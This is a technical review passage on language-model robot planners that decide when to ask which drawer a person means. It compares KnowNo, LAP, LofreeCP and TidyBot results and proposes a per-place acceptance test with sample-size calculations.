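A feasibility score doesn't correct a preference between two usable drawers. If both get a score of 1, the probabilities remain 0.80 and 0.12. The score could also make the robot act when it should ask. In KnowNo's Coke prompt, the options named a bottom drawer that was missing from the scene description. If the software checked drawers the same way it checks other objects, it would reduce the bottom drawer's probability to zero and leave only the top drawer. Mullen and Manocha used KnowNo's tasks, in which each drawer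 was the intended one equally often, and didn't report the results by drawer.

Ivanova and colleagues compared five methods on *AmbiK*, their set of paired clear and ambiguous kitchen tasks. Besides KnowNo and LAP, they tested LofreeCP, which samples several answers and estimates uncertainty from how much they agree. In the Binary method, the model gives one answer and labels it certain or uncertain. The fifth method never asks. They calibrated on 100 examples and tested on 800. The table gives the help rate in percent on clear tasks, followed by the rate on tasks that depend on the person's preference, where the robot should always ask:

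| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 58, 56 | 52, 50 |
| LAP | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |
| LofreeCP | 34, 24 | 22, 18 | 100, 99 | 75, 77 |
| Binary | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No combination of method and model asked for help noticeably more often on ambiguous tasks than on clear ones; the largest increase was two percentage points. LofreeCP with Llama-2-7B asked on nearly every task, clear or ambiguous, so its high help rate on ambiguous tasks doesn't show that it detected the ambiguity. The paper also measures whether the set of options grew when the instruction became ambiguous, but its text and table report conflicting results, so the help rates are more reliable evidence.

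Ivanova and colleagues also ran LAP on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, and it succeeded 17% of the time, far below KnowNo's 79%. Mullen and Manocha had found that LAP did better than KnowNo with every model they tried, including a version of GPT-3.5. Neither paper explains why the results conflict, so it makes sense to test LAP on one's own tasks before using it.

*AmbiK* doesn't measure place preference either. It splits its results by the kind of knowledge that resolves the ambiguity: personal preference, common sense or safety. Many of its ambiguous tasks involve objects that differ obviously, such as a glass food container and a plastic one. If a planner favoured the glass one, the reason could be the material, so the result would be little evidence of a preference for one drawer over another.

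### Learning which place a person means

People would tire of a robot that asks about the same drawer every day, but it needs the information in their answers. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can turn a few such answers into general rules. The robot tidied a room by putting objects where a particular person wanted them. If the person said that yellow shirts go in the drawer and dark purple ones in the closet, the model might summarise this as "light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet". The robot then applied the rule to clothes it hadn't seen. The model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects in a text benchmark, and the real robot put away 85.0% of the objects in its tests.

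TidyBot replaces the model's default with the person's own habit. It can also capture habits that vary by object, such as putting cans in the top drawer and batteries in the bottom one, which a preference for one drawer cannot. But it doesn't address when to ask, and its average scores don't show whether it wrongly chose some places more often than others.

A few answers are not enough for the robot to stop asking altogether. If someone has meant the top drawer all five times, the true share of times they mean it could plausibly be as low as 57%. By the earlier rule, if choosing the wrong drawer is as bad as asking five questions, the robot should act without asking only above 80%. The low end of the plausible range passes 80% only after about 16 consecutive top-drawer answers. The robot can reach that point sooner with a sensible rule about types of object, because answers about cans then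 also count for jars, but only if the person treats cans and jars alike.

The software should store what the person said, not what the robot did. Otherwise, each time the robot opens the top drawer without asking, it adds another top-drawer example to its records, even if the person wanted a different drawer. The software should also keep separate records for each member of the household, since their habits may differ.

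### An acceptance test

The published results for these planners don't break down success by the place the person meant, so anyone who has to approve a system needs to make that comparison. The test should use requests that weren't used to set the thresholds or write the examples. It needs requests that fit two places equally well, in many rooms, and requests that name each place. The robot should use the same list order, or the same correction for order, as it will in service.

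For each intended place, the tester reports how often the prediction set contained that place, how often the robot asked, and how often it acted on the wrong place. The figures for clear requests belong in a separate table, because without them a robot that always asks would get perfect scores.

With ambiguous requests written for the test, one run is enough to score both intentions, because the words, the scene and the robot's set are the same whichever drawer the person means. If the set holds only the top drawer, the run counts as a success for someone who meant the top drawer and a failure for someone who meant the bottom one. The gap in success between the two places is therefore the share of requests with only the top drawer in the set minus the share with only the bottom drawer. The help rate is always the same for both intentions, so an equal help rate doesn't show that the robot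 is fair.

Requests recorded from real people are different, because the object or the room may hint at the intended place. The tester then has to compare two separate groups. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates for the two places, the number of requests needed for each place is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If each run counts for both places, the total is 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*², where *d* is the gap and *s* is the share of requests for which only one of the two drawers enters the set. The table assumes that at least one drawer always does:

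| Success when the person means the top drawer | Success when the person means the bottom drawer | Total requests, two separate groups | Total requests, each scored for both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 48 | 28 |
| 95% | 75% | 94 | 52 |
| 95% | 85% | 276 | 150 |
| 95% | 90% | 864 | 464 |

These numbers are approximate, and exact tests need somewhat larger samples, especially in the top row. Each request should come from a different scene. The cup experiment in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* had 20 ambiguous instructions. Even with ten in each bin, comparing the two bins could reliably have detected only a gap of about 50 points or more.

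The test also needs a minimum success rate for each place, because the gap can be small when both do badly. To be 95% confident that success for the bottom drawer is above 85%, the tester can require no failures in 19 requests, at most one in 30, or at most two in 40. The longer versions are fairer to a good planner. A planner with a true success rate of 95% would pass the 19-request version only 38% of the time, but the 40-request version 68% of the time.

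Finally, some runs have to use the real robot, with a person who has a particular drawer in mind and answers the robot's questions. If the person says "the bottom one" and the planner chooses that drawer, but the arm still opens the top one, the fault is in the control model, and changing the planner's thresholds won't fix it.
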